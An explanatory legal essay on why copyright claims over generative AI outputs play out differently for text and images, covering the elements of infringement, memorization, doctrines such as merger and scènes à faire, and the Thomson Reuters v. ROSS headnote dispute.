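# Why Copying Claims Against Generative AI Differ Between Text and Images

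## What a copying claim must prove, and where a model can copy

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, sound or video in response to a prompt, usually a line or two of typed instructions. Developers train them on very large collections of existing works, many of them in copyright. Copyright lets an author control who may reproduce, adapt, distribute, publicly perform or publicly display a work. When a model produces a passage or picture that resembles an earlier work, the owner of that work may sue for infringement. Dozens of lawsuits over generative AI were pending in the United States by May 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released that month in pre-publication form.

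A copying claim requires more than resemblance. Copyright protects expression, meaning the author's own way of putting something, but anyone may use the ideas, facts and conventions behind it. A court therefore has to separate the protected expression in the earlier work from the rest before it can tell whether the output contains anything that belonged to the claimant. This separation tends to work differently for prose and pictures, so similar claims can have different outcomes. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the medium itself. A news article is mostly fact and a cartoon frame usually contains a character, and either of these might matter more than whether the work is made of words or lines.

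### The elements of a claim

American courts take the elements of infringement from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). The claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Lower courts usually split the second requirement into copying in fact and substantial similarity. Copying in fact means that the resemblance came from the earlier work and not from chance, common usage or a shared source. Substantial similarity means that the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe.

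Validity is rarely hard to prove. A work is original if its author created it independently and with some minimal creativity, and in *Feist* the Court described the required level of creativity as extremely low. The other two elements are usually harder to prove, and the facts of *Feist* show why they need separate proof.

Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which published directories covering larger regions, asked for a licence to use the listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copyists. There was no serious doubt that Feist had copied, but Rural still lost because names, towns and telephone numbers in alphabetical order contain no expression of Rural's own.

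The U.S. Supreme Court also described the reverse situation, in which two poets, neither aware of the other, happen to compose identical poems. Because neither copied the other, each owns a copyright and neither has infringed. Most of the difficult questions about a model's output fall between this example and the planted listings. A claimant has to show where the words or the picture came from, and then show that the copied material was protected.

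### How the two kinds of model generate

A language model works on tokens, which are numbers standing for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system around the model picks one of the more likely tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A page of prose takes several hundred repetitions. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer feeds in real text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to make that token more likely. After training on enough text, the model will put a high probability on "foolishness" after Dickens's "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of".

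Some continuations become close to certain. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a small test by Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues on Meta's Llama 3 model. They used the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, so general knowledge of English gives little reason to predict it. After "Colorless", the model assigned a probability of 20% to "green" and more than 90% to each word after that. A system sampling directly from those probabilities would therefore finish Chomsky's sentence at least one time in seven (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.15). The test does not address whether anyone could own five words.

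Diffusion models, a popular type of image generator, make pictures by removing noise. In training, the developer adds random noise to a captioned picture and has the model predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The amount of noise varies from a light speckle to almost complete static, so the model learns to handle every level. To generate a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and the user's prompt. The model estimates which part is noise, the system removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until a picture remains. The prompt guides every estimate, so the same starting noise could become a castle or a cat depending on the prompt. All parts of the picture form together, with the rough layout settling before the fine detail.

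Image models usually use diffusion, though some predict image tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts text. A language model writes in the same units as a book, so its output can match the book exactly, and anyone can count the matching words. A diffusion model starts from random static, and its output will seldom match a photograph pixel for pixel, even where a viewer could not tell the two apart, so someone has to decide how close an image must be to count as a copy.

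### The three places where a model can copy

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making and use of a generative model into eight stages. Authors create works, people digitize them, and developers compile the data into training sets. Training on those sets produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular purpose, and deployment puts it inside a product. Users then generate outputs, and developers keep adjusting the system based on ratings. Someone bringing a copying claim has three places to look for a copy: the training files, the weights and the output.

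The training files are the simplest case. A developer downloads works, moves them between storage systems, converts their formats and prepares filtered subsets. The developer copies the data again to faster storage before training, and the system loads works into memory in batches during training. The U.S. Copyright Office has little doubt that assembling such a dataset involves the reproduction right, and says that deleting the files afterwards does not change the analysis. The copies in memory are more arguable because they may not last long enough to count. Since the developer copies whole works, including their protected expression, the exclusions from copyright rarely help it at this stage, and the argument is mostly about fair use.

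Copying is harder to show in the weights, because they are a long list of numbers that nobody can read as a novel. Whether they contain copies depends on memorization, which means that a model has retained a training item closely enough to produce it again. Researchers usually test for memorization by extraction, which means getting a model to output a memorized training item. In one instance that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, an image model given only the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a near-identical version of a portrait from its training data. The prompt supplied only a name, so the photograph must have come from the weights. Weights can contain a copy even though they are only numbers. A JPEG file also stores a picture as numerical coefficients, and it counts as a copy because a machine can turn the coefficients back into the picture.

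The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Office that this account cannot be complete. The weights of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, take up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the training set takes up around 80,000. With roughly two billion pictures in that set, the weights have room for about two bytes per picture, less than a single uncompressed colour pixel. The model therefore cannot store every picture, but it could still store a few nearly whole and most of them not at all. This is consistent with the Office's position that copying the weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question.

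Resemblance to an earlier work becomes visible in a model's output. Users have obtained near-exact replicas of film stills, recognizable copyrighted characters and text from news stories, and the U.S. Copyright Office considers such outputs likely to infringe. The exclusions matter most here because an output may take much, little or nothing from an earlier work. Some products search the web while answering and add the retrieved pages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A sentence that matches a news story may then come from a page the system copied seconds earlier, in which case the match would not show whether the weights contain the story.

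### What copyright leaves out

The broadest exclusion covers ideas and facts. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, in title 17 of the United States Code, denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Feist* that this exclusion includes facts, because the first person to report a fact has discovered rather than created it. A census taker, for example, copies population figures from the world. Ideas are excluded because the Constitution allows copyright in order to promote the progress of knowledge, which requires that later authors can build on earlier authors' ideas. In the Court's example, President Ford could not stop others from repeating the bare historical facts in his autobiography, but he could stop them from copying his "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures".

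The short-phrases rule excludes names, titles, slogans and other short phrases from copyright. It appears in *Material not subject to copyright* (1959), 37 C.F.R. § 202.1(a). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright*, such phrases contain too little authorship, even if they are novel, distinctive or clever puns. The rule covers character names and catchphrases. Neither document gives a word limit for a short phrase.

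The same clause of the regulation also excludes "familiar symbols or designs", the nearest equivalent for pictures. The U.S. Copyright Office's examples include polka dots, the peace symbol, the fleur-de-lis and simple emoticons, but it will register a larger design that incorporates them if the whole is creative enough. The regulation excludes phrases because they are short, even if they are new, but symbols because they are already familiar. It has no equivalent rule for small pictures, though a new drawing can still fail if it is not creative enough.

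Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect expression when an idea can be expressed in only one or very few ways. Lawyers trace the doctrine to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Selden*, from the October term of 1879, although the opinion does not use the word "merger". Charles Selden had published a book explaining a new system of book-keeping, with blank forms attached. The forms arranged columns and headings to show a day's, a week's or a month's business on one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books on a similar plan with differently arranged columns. Selden's side argued that nobody could use the system without substantially the same ruled lines, and that selling such books therefore infringed. The Court accepted that premise but held that forms people need to practise an art are "necessary incidents to the art" and pass to the public along with it. A monopoly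 on a system requires a patent, and an examiner must first check the patent claim for novelty.

In *Morrissey v. the Procter & Gamble Company* (1967), the First Circuit applied the same reasoning to ordinary prose. Frank Morrissey owned the copyright in the rules for a sweepstakes that used entrants' social security numbers. He offered the scheme to Procter & Gamble and received no reply. The company later ran a similar sweepstakes, and Morrissey claimed that its first rule copied his. The court ruled for the company because there are only a few ways to explain how to enter such a contest, and a claimant who registered a handful of wordings could otherwise own the contest itself. English law is less receptive to this reasoning. In *Ibcos Computers v. Barclays Mercantile* (1994), the judge was uncomfortable with the view that copyright cannot protect the only possible expression of an idea.

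*Baker* also discusses pictures. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that its remarks did not apply to "pictorial illustrations addressed to the taste", because "their form is their essence". The Court was distinguishing works that people enjoy from works that people use, and it included both words and pictures in each group. It put ornamental pictures with poetry, and technical diagrams, which it described as standing in the place of words, with technical prose. The passage as a whole therefore does not support reading *Baker* as an early statement that pictures get more protection than text.

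The last exclusion is scènes à faire, a French theatrical term for the scene that a play cannot do without. In copyright it means elements standard to a genre or dictated by a subject, which anyone may use. Judge Leon Yankwich brought the term into American law in *Cain v. Universal Pictures* (1942). The crime novelist James M. Cain had written a novel, *Serenade*, in which a singer and a young woman shelter from a storm in a church. A Universal film put its two stars in the same situation, and the scriptwriter admitted having read the book. Both versions included prayer, hunger and someone playing the church piano. Yankwich found that such details are more or less unavoidable for any writer who strands two people in a church overnight, and Cain lost. If the first author to use a stock situation could own its standard elements, nobody else could write the scene.

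Merger and scènes à faire overlap, and courts often apply them together. The First Circuit distinguished them in *CMM Cable Rep v. Ocean Coast Properties* (1996). Merger applies where an idea can't be separated from its expression. Scènes à faire applies even where it can, because a common setting leads different authors to the same material. For example, a writer could put two people in a church during a storm and leave out the prayer, but the doctrine still covers the prayer because most writers would include it.

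### Thin protection and the order of comparison

A work may consist almost entirely of unprotected elements and still have a valid copyright. The author then owns the selection and arrangement of those elements. In *Feist*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the copyright in a compilation of facts "thin" because a competitor may take every fact in it as long as the competing work does not repeat the same selection and arrangement. Thin protection in this sense protects only against near-identical copying. The idea applies beyond directories to any work that combines freely usable elements in a protected way.

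A court needs a sequence of steps to apply all this. The best-known one comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a software case the Second Circuit decided in 1992. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai used the old employer's code in an Altai product. When Altai's management found out, it had programmers who had not worked on the copied version rewrite the product. The court had to decide whether the rewritten program, which no longer contained the copied code, was still too similar in structure.

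The *Altai* test has three steps. In the first, abstraction, the court breaks the earlier program into levels, from individual lines of code up through the modules and their organization to the program's general purpose. In the second, filtration, it removes from each level whatever copyright does not cover: ideas, elements dictated by efficiency (merger), elements dictated by outside requirements (scènes à faire), and anything in the public domain. In the third, comparison, it decides whether the defendant took a substantial part of what is left. In *Altai* very little was left, and the rewritten program did not infringe.

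The order affects the result. A court that compared first would see a long list of resemblances, many of them unprotected, and might be impressed by the total. The level of a resemblance also matters. Literal copying takes the exact words or picture, while non-literal copying takes plot, character, composition or structure. The more abstract the resemblance, the closer it is to a bare idea. Judge Learned Hand, whose 1930 opinion in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* is the source of this idea of levels, wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix" the boundary between idea and expression. The levels are easier to name for a novel (sentences, scenes, plot, theme) than for a painting.

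A defendant who has copied protected expression can still win on fair use, the US defence that excuses some copying. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work, without a fixed formula. The defendant carries the burden of proof. A defendant doesn't need the defence for an output that contains no protected expression, because there is no infringement to excuse. Courts have begun to apply fair use to AI training, where it is the main defence.

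### Six sample outputs

The sample outputs below allow a side-by-side comparison of text and images using the same questions. In each example, the claimant is assumed to own a valid copyright in the earlier work, which may or may not have been in the model's training files.

| Sample | What the model produces | What the claimant points to | Kind of resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A stock sentence, such as "She let out a breath she didn't know she had been holding" | The same sentence in the claimant's novel | Literal |
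| B | 300 consecutive words of a novel | The same 300 words in the published book | Literal |
| C | A detailed summary of that novel's plot, in new wording | The novel's events, characters and their order | Non-literal |
| D | A generic knight on a hill at sunset | A painting of a knight on a hill at sunset | Non-literal |
| E | A famous cartoon character in a new pose | The character as it appears in earlier drawings and films | Non-literal |
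| F | A near-duplicate of a stock photograph | The photograph | Literal, or very nearly |

The samples also form rough pairs, each with one text and one image. A and D each contain something that many people have produced before. B and F reproduce a particular work at length or in full. C and E reuse much of what an author invented without repeating any one page or drawing. If the medium were the real cause of the difference between text and image claims, claims over the two samples in a pair should come out differently even when the samples are otherwise alike.

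## Separating protected wording from common wording in a text

A court can filter a text one level at a time, from single words up through phrases, sentences and passages to the plot and theme. It mostly removes words and short phrases, which are too small to own, and themes, which are too abstract. It usually keeps long runs of the author's sentences and detailed sequences of invented events. If a passage describes real events, the court must also remove the facts.

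### Words and phrases

The short-phrases rule excludes most of the material at this level from protection. A longer phrase may also be unprotected because the claimant did not come up with it. *Acuff-Rose Music v. Jostens* (1998) concerned a country song, "You've Got to Stand for Something", whose lyrics include the warning that otherwise "you'll fall for anything". Jostens, which sells class rings, used nearly the same sentence in its advertising, and the song's publisher sued. The evidence showed that the saying was old and that Martin Luther King, Malcolm X and Ginger Rogers were among those who had used it before. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Jostens because the line was not original, as the saying was already so widely used that the songwriters were unlikely to have invented it.

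The decision depended on evidence of earlier use, so a defendant who calls a phrase a cliché has to show that other people used it before the claimant did. Popularity alone doesn't show this, since thousands of people may repeat a line because they are quoting the film it came from.

European law is more open than American law to claims over short extracts. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company printed each search term it found in a newspaper article with the five words on either side, eleven words in all. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that copyright does not cover single words but can cover an eleven-word extract if the choice, order and combination of the words express the author's own intellectual creation. It left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts met that test. Someone suing over eleven words in the United States would have to meet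 a similar originality requirement and also overcome the short-phrases rule.

A claimant may have many short matches instead of one long one. Irena Narell found facts and phrases from her history of San Francisco's Jewish families in a romantic novel by Cynthia Freeman. In *Narell v. Freeman* (1989), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for Freeman. Anyone could use the facts, and the phrases were mostly ordinary, so little remained to compare. The same reasoning would apply to a language model's answer that contains twenty separate five-word phrases from a book. A court that filters the phrases one by one could easily remove all hundred words.

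### Sentences and passages

It is harder to predict whether a sentence is protected. A sentence that states a simple rule or fact may have few alternatives, as with the sweepstakes instructions in *Morrissey*, while a sentence of similar length describing a face may have thousands. The number of alternatives grows quickly as a passage gets longer. If a writer had a real choice at only one word in ten, with two options each time, a ten-word sentence would have two possible versions, but a 300-word passage would have 2³⁰, which is more than a billion. Actual choices are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it explains why merger almost never removes protection from a long passage.

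A copyist cannot break a passage into commonplace pieces and claim that each piece is free to use. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), a biographer had quoted and closely paraphrased the novelist J. D. Salinger's letters. The Second Circuit accepted that an ordinary phrase often does not qualify for copyright by itself. Anyone may therefore use the phrase, but that does not entitle them to copy the sequence of creative expression around it. *Feist* applies a similar principle to the arrangement of a directory.

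*Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) shows that copying a few hundred words can infringe copyright. Harper & Row was about to publish President Ford's memoirs and had sold *Time* magazine the right to print excerpts first. *The Nation*, a political magazine, obtained the manuscript and ran its own article of about 2,250 words before *Time* could. Much of the article restated facts, but between 300 and 400 words quoted Ford directly. The Second Circuit excluded the historical facts and the words of other people whom Ford quoted, which left about 300 words of protected expression. It ruled for the magazine on fair use, but the Supreme Court reversed.

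The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It did not decide how much of the remaining material was protected, because *The Nation* had admitted to copying the quotations, and those were enough to decide the case. Even among the quotations, the Court thought Ford's phrase for the White House tapes, the "smoking gun", might be inseparable from the idea it expressed. But the magazine had also used Ford's personal descriptions of public figures, and reporting the facts did not require his wording.

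The case did not make 300 words a threshold. The parties were arguing about fair use, and the Court gave considerable weight to Ford's right to decide when the memoirs would first appear. It also thought the quotations came from the most important parts of the book. A defendant who copied 300 words from the middle of a novel published decades ago might have a better fair use argument, but would still have copied 300 words of protected expression, because neither the age of the book nor the importance of the passage affects filtering.

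### Plot and theme

Judge Learned Hand explained in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* that copyright has to protect more than a text's exact words, since otherwise a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. It is difficult to decide how much more. Hand described leaving out more and more of a work's events, which produces a series of increasingly general descriptions of it. At some point in the series, the descriptions stop being the author's expression and become unprotected ideas.

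The case concerned Anne Nichols's play *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman and both fathers object. Four descriptions of it, from the most specific to the most general, might be:

1. The dialogue as Nichols wrote it.
2. The sequence of scenes, in which Abie passes Rose off as Jewish and the couple go through three wedding ceremonies, one Protestant, one Jewish and one Catholic.
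3. A Jewish and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, grandchildren arrive and the families make peace.
4. Love overcomes prejudice.

Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys* matched the play only at the third level. The film's families were neighbours who disliked each other for reasons unrelated to religion, and much of its plot concerned a fortune that the Jewish father wrongly believed was his. Hand was willing to suppose that the play's success had led Universal to take its general outline, but that outline was too general for Nichols to own.

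Hand treated characters in the same way. The less an author has developed a character, the less copyright protects it. If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a later writer might infringe by copying Sir Toby Belch closely enough, but anyone could write about a riotous knight who drinks and disturbs the household.

Scènes à faire removes more from protection at this level. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2019) summarized *Nicassio v. Viacom*, a dispute that the writer of a children's story, *Rocky*, lost to the makers of a television film, *Albert*. Both works are about an evergreen that wants to become a famous Christmas tree. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, approved a broad version of the doctrine, which covers incidents that "naturally flow" from a premise as well as those that necessarily do. The broad version could exclude much more from protection, because very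 few incidents are strictly necessary in such a story, but a writer would naturally include other trees that doubt the evergreen and a journey to the city.

### Why facts and instructions leave less to protect

In his 1962 history *Who Destroyed the Hindenburg?*, A. A. Hoehling concluded that a crew member named Eric Spehl had sabotaged the German airship, which burned in New Jersey in 1937. Michael Mooney later consulted Hoehling's book and published a more literary one with the same culprit, and Universal adapted Mooney's book as a film. In *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980), the Second Circuit ruled against Hoehling before trial.

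In *Hoehling*, the court filtered out more than names and dates. It treated Hoehling's theory of the sabotage as free for others to use because it was an interpretation of historical events. It also excluded scenes in a German beer hall, the greeting "Heil Hitler" and the singing of the German national anthem as scènes à faire, because a writer could hardly portray the period without them. The remaining similarities were scattered phrases and the order of events, which was mostly chronological. The court observed that copying from a history rarely infringes unless the later author takes the expression wholesale.

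Hoehling's plot would have been much easier to protect if he had invented the airship, the crew and the saboteur. When a court filters unprotected material out of a history or a news report, it can remove an entire sequence of events at once because the events happened. A novelist's events are invented, so the court has to justify each removal by showing that the material is general, stock or commonplace.

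Some material in manuals is unprotected for a related reason. Section 102(b) excludes procedures and systems from copyright, so anyone may use the steps for changing a tyre, and the number of ways to state them clearly is limited. The Seventh Circuit applied this to recipes made with Dannon yogurt in *Publications International v. Meredith* (1996). It held that copyright did not cover the recipes, which consisted of ingredients and directions for combining them, but suggested that the result could be different for recipes with stories or commentary among the instructions.

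These exclusions affect non-literal claims more than literal ones. Anyone may retell the events in a news story, but 300 consecutive words copied from it will contain the reporter's choices about phrasing, emphasis and detail. A court would find fewer such choices in a news story than in a novel, and fewer still in a parts list. Legal summaries are especially difficult because they are short, must be accurate, and restate the words of judges, which nobody owns. The leading modern case on legal summaries arose from training an AI system.

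### The Westlaw headnotes

Westlaw, an online legal research service owned by the publisher Thomson Reuters, displays headnotes above each judicial opinion that briefly state its points of law. Ross Intelligence, a startup that wanted to compete with Westlaw, built a search engine that let users ask legal questions in plain English. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) set out these facts for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026.

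Ross's system answered each question with passages from a collection of about ten million judicial opinions and generated no new text. Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write examples from which the system could learn which passages answered which questions. LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" according to how well they answered it. The drafters turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions because this was an easy way to frame questions. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

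The dispute over filtering was about whether memo questions resembled headnotes because the drafters had copied the headnotes or because both restated the same sentences from judges' opinions. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes for which the question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge handling the case in the District of Delaware, compared all three texts for each headnote and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them, or 79%. The other 587 could still be protected, but Thomson Reuters could not win on them without a trial.

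The actual headnotes were under seal, so Bibas made up an example from a sentence in *Feist* that defines originality, as FindLaw's copy of the February 2025 ruling explains. The main differences between the three versions are these:

| *Feist* opinion | Sample headnote | Sample memo question |
|---|---|---|
| "Original, as the term is used in copyright" | "Originality, for copyright purposes" | "originality for copyright purposes" |
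| "means only that" | "means that" | "Does … mean that" |
| "by the author (as opposed to copied from other works)" | Omitted | Omitted |
| "possesses at least" | "has" | "has" |

The question follows the headnote wherever the headnote departs from the opinion, so a reader can easily see that it came from the headnote. The editor's protected expression is much harder to find. Of the headnote's 18 words, 14 appear in the same order in *Feist*. Filtering out the U.S. Supreme Court's words leaves "originality", "for", "purposes" and "has", along with the editor's decision about what to cut. This was only an illustration, and the 2,243 headnotes may have departed further from their opinions. Still, it shows that material too slight to be an obvious candidate for copyright can be enough to prove copying in fact.

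### Whether the headnotes were original

Ross framed the issue on appeal as whether anyone can own "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding", according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page on the AI lawsuit tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Ross's main evidence was Westlaw's instructions to editors, which told them to generally follow the court's language. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* reports Ross's argument that an editor who follows such instructions adds nothing original, and that industry convention determines the form of a headnote anyway.

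Ross also relied on *Matthew Bender v. West Publishing* (1998), in which the Second Circuit found too little creativity in some of the material that West, now part of Thomson Reuters, added to its case reports. That decision gives Ross limited support because it concerned additions such as lawyers' names and details of later proceedings, and the competitor planned to leave out West's headnotes.

The instructions to editors also support Thomson Reuters's position. They require each headnote to make sense to someone who has not read the opinion, so an editor may have to add context that the judge's sentence lacks. They also limit headnotes to 800 characters where possible, so an editor has to decide which facts are essential. Thomson Reuters argued that these decisions about wording and context are creative, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw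 copying*. A heading in its brief, Thomson Reuters (2025), states that the U.S. Supreme Court has already held headnotes copyrightable. The usual authority for this is *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), which upheld a law reporter's copyright in the parts of the reports he had written himself, including headnotes. *Callaghan* establishes that headnotes as a category can be copyrighted, but it does not settle whether a particular headnote that closely follows the judge's sentence is original.

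Bibas's more ambitious theory would protect even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion. According to the ABA Journal, he compared an editor who picks one sentence from a long opinion to a sculptor, who makes a protected work by choosing what to cut from a block of marble that nobody can copyright.

Two of Ross's supporters pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Project DISCO, a site run by a technology trade association that also backed Ross, summarizes their objection that an opinion is already "highly sculpted" when the editor gets it. The judge has already written the sentence that the editor selects, whereas uncut marble contains no statue. Sculptors can also carve different figures from the same block, but editors looking for the holding of a case should often choose the same sentence, which would suggest that the choice depends more on the opinion than on the editor.

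The theory would not stop a lawyer from quoting an opinion directly, because a lawyer who takes a sentence from the opinion has not copied it from Westlaw. In practice, someone who finds the sentence through its headnote and then quotes it would have a problem, since the two texts are identical and it would be hard to show which one they copied.

The Third Circuit affirmed the decision. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the undisputed evidence showed a "creative spark" in Thomson Reuters's materials, the low standard set by *Feist*. The court also rejected Ross's fair use defence. The court's conclusion on originality is easier to defend than the marble analogy, because Bibas had selected the 2,243 headnotes for their differences from the opinions. The court could find some originality in an editor's rewording without deciding that a bare quotation would have any.

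Even thin protection would have been enough for Thomson Reuters, because the questions in the 2,243 examples were very close to the headnotes. A competitor who read a headnote and restated the rule in its own words would have a much stronger defense.

### Whether the headnotes merged with the law

Merger was a separate defence that could defeat a claim over even an original headnote. Judge Bibas rejected it in one sentence, reasoning that "there are many ways to express points of law", as the law firm Mintz (2025) reported. Mintz noticed a tension between this reasoning and his willingness to protect headnotes that repeat an opinion verbatim.

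The Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters's victory. Three days later, Authors Alliance published *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing in its subtitle that the court "Gets Merger Wrong". Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who favour wide access to knowledge, had filed a brief supporting Ross, and other supporters of Ross had invoked merger in their briefs.

The argument for merger is strongest when a legal rule is short and its wording matters. A lawyer who changes "reasonable belief" to "honest belief" has changed the rule, since a person can honestly believe something unreasonable. Many of the alternatives to a headnote that a computer could produce would therefore be wrong, and others would be too clumsy to use. If publishers can each own one of the few good versions, there may be none left for later publishers. The First Circuit had the same worry in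 *Morrissey*.

The Third Circuit had considered merger before, in *Silvertop Associates v. Kangaroo Manufacturing*, a dispute over a full-body banana costume. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* records that merger did not apply because designers have many other ways to make a costume resemble a banana. They can change the length, curve or shade of yellow and still have a recognizable banana. An editor has less freedom when stating a rule of law because the purpose is more precise. That precision would narrow the choices for an engineering diagram as much as for a headnote.

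Thomson Reuters has a good reply to the merger argument, based on how the 2,243 headnotes were chosen. Each differed substantially from the opinion it described, and presumably most were accurate, so each point of law had at least two usable statements, one by the judge and one by the editor. Nobody owned the judge's version, and Ross had access to millions of opinions. LegalEase could have written its questions from those opinions instead. Merger is meant for people who have no real alternative, and the drafters used the headnotes because they were convenient.

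This answers Ross's merger argument for the typical headnote, but not for every headnote, because two possible wordings may still count as "very few". The more than two thousand headnotes probably include some, such as those stating the elements of a common claim, that any competent editor would write in almost the same way. Bibas compared the texts one by one to decide whether LegalEase had copied them, but gave a single general answer on merger. A court could apply the doctrine more carefully by removing those headnotes individually while keeping most of the result.

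Supporters of Thomson Reuters focused more on the government edicts doctrine, under which judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in the law they write. American National Standards Institute (2025), in a brief filed with other organizations, argued that Ross was wrong to extend the doctrine to private authors who write about law. This distinction is sound, but it establishes only who may own a headnote. It does not show that a given headnote contains anything copyright can protect, which is the question that merger and originality address.

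The originality issue may have received less attention than it deserved. According to MLex, a legal news service, the judges largely avoided it at the oral argument in June 2026 and seemed ready to focus on fair use. Ross has since asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* quotes Ross's complaint that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

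Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the Third Circuit also stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case. Users of Ross's product saw only the words of judges, so there was no output for a court to filter. The reasoning on originality should still apply to generative AI, because whether a headnote is protected does not depend on who copied it or why. If a chatbot answered a legal question with a Westlaw headnote almost word for word, Thomson Reuters could cite this decision to show that short, factual, heavily constrained prose can contain protected expression.

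### What remains of the three text samples

Sample A was the stock sentence, "She let out a breath she didn't know she had been holding". Filtering would probably leave none of it protected. A defendant would collect earlier novels containing the sentence, as in *Acuff-Rose*, and argue that the claimant did not originate it. That argument would fail against the novelist who wrote it first, but that novelist would still face the short-phrases rule. The rule has no word limit, so the outcome for a twelve-word sentence is uncertain. The sentence is also a conventional way to show relief. The first author would have a better chance in Europe, where *Infopaq* allows for protection of an eleven-word extract.

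Nearly all of sample B, the 300 consecutive words of a novel, is protected. A court would set aside the characters' names, any clichés, and any lines the novelist had quoted from an older work. The sequence of words would still be protected even if many of its parts were ordinary, for the reason given in *Salinger*. In a historical novel, the court would also set aside the facts, but the claimant in this example is relying on the words. The main exception would be a passage the novelist did not write, such as a long extract from a nineteenth-century letter.

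Sample C, the detailed plot summary, is the hardest to filter. The model used new wording, so the claimant has to rely on the events, their order and the characters. A court would first remove the theme and the basic premise, then stock incidents. A court that followed *Nicassio* would also remove incidents that flow naturally from the premise. What remains depends on the summary's detail. Nothing would remain of two sentences about feuding fathers and a secret marriage, but a summary that followed *Abie's Irish Rose* scene by scene, with Rose's false identity and the three weddings, would still contain a substantial part of what Nichols invented.

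A summary of Hoehling's book at the same level of detail would contain almost no protected expression, because the events were historical and even the theory of sabotage was free to use. Both summaries would be text, so the medium cannot be the reason the other contains so much more.

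## Separating protected expression from common elements in a picture

A picture has no agreed units like the words and sentences of a text. Viewers see subject, composition, light and colour together, and a judge who lists them separately tends to end up with elements anyone may use, such as a man, a hat, a low camera angle and a grey sky. Courts still filter out the unprotected elements of pictures, and often remove a great deal, but it is harder to predict what they will leave.

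### Why a picture is hard to take apart

Pixels don't help separate protected expression from common elements in a picture. Flipping a photograph left to right changes almost every pixel, but viewers still recognize it, whereas reversing the order of the words on a page makes the page unreadable. The photographer's choices of pose, angle, lighting and so on are what matter to a viewer, but they cause a different problem.

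In the Ninth Circuit's *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), Judge Paul Watford compared photographs with novels and films. After a court removes a novel's ideas and stock elements, many protected parts remain, including its dialogue and sequence of events, but a photograph has no protected parts if the court looks at each one separately. A photographer who finds a new lighting technique, for example, cannot stop others from using it. Copyright protects only the photographer's selection and arrangement of the parts, much as it protects a compiler's arrangement of a directory.

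In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company* (2005), Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal trial court in Manhattan doubted that anyone can separate idea from expression in a picture at all.

Jonathan Mannion photographed the basketball player Kevin Garnett for a magazine. He shot from below, with Garnett standing against clouds in a white T-shirt and a lot of jewellery. An advertising agency got permission to use the photograph in a mock-up of a Coors beer advertisement. For the billboard, it used another photographer's picture of a different man, with similar clothes, jewellery, pose, lighting and sky. The billboard was black and white, reversed left to right, and showed only the man's torso.

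Coors argued that the two pictures shared only an idea, a young Black man wearing a white T-shirt and a lot of jewellery. Kaplan replied that the "idea" of a photograph can be almost anything. An earlier case concerned two pictures of a businessman's shoes at the top of a tall building, with the street far below. The idea might be a businessman contemplating suicide, his view of his own shoes and the street, or the desperation of professional life in a city. If the idea is the man's view, it accounts for most of the similarity between the pictures, but if it is suicide or desperation, they share far more than the idea, because a photographer could convey either in many other ways. A court could therefore decide the case by choosing how to describe the picture.

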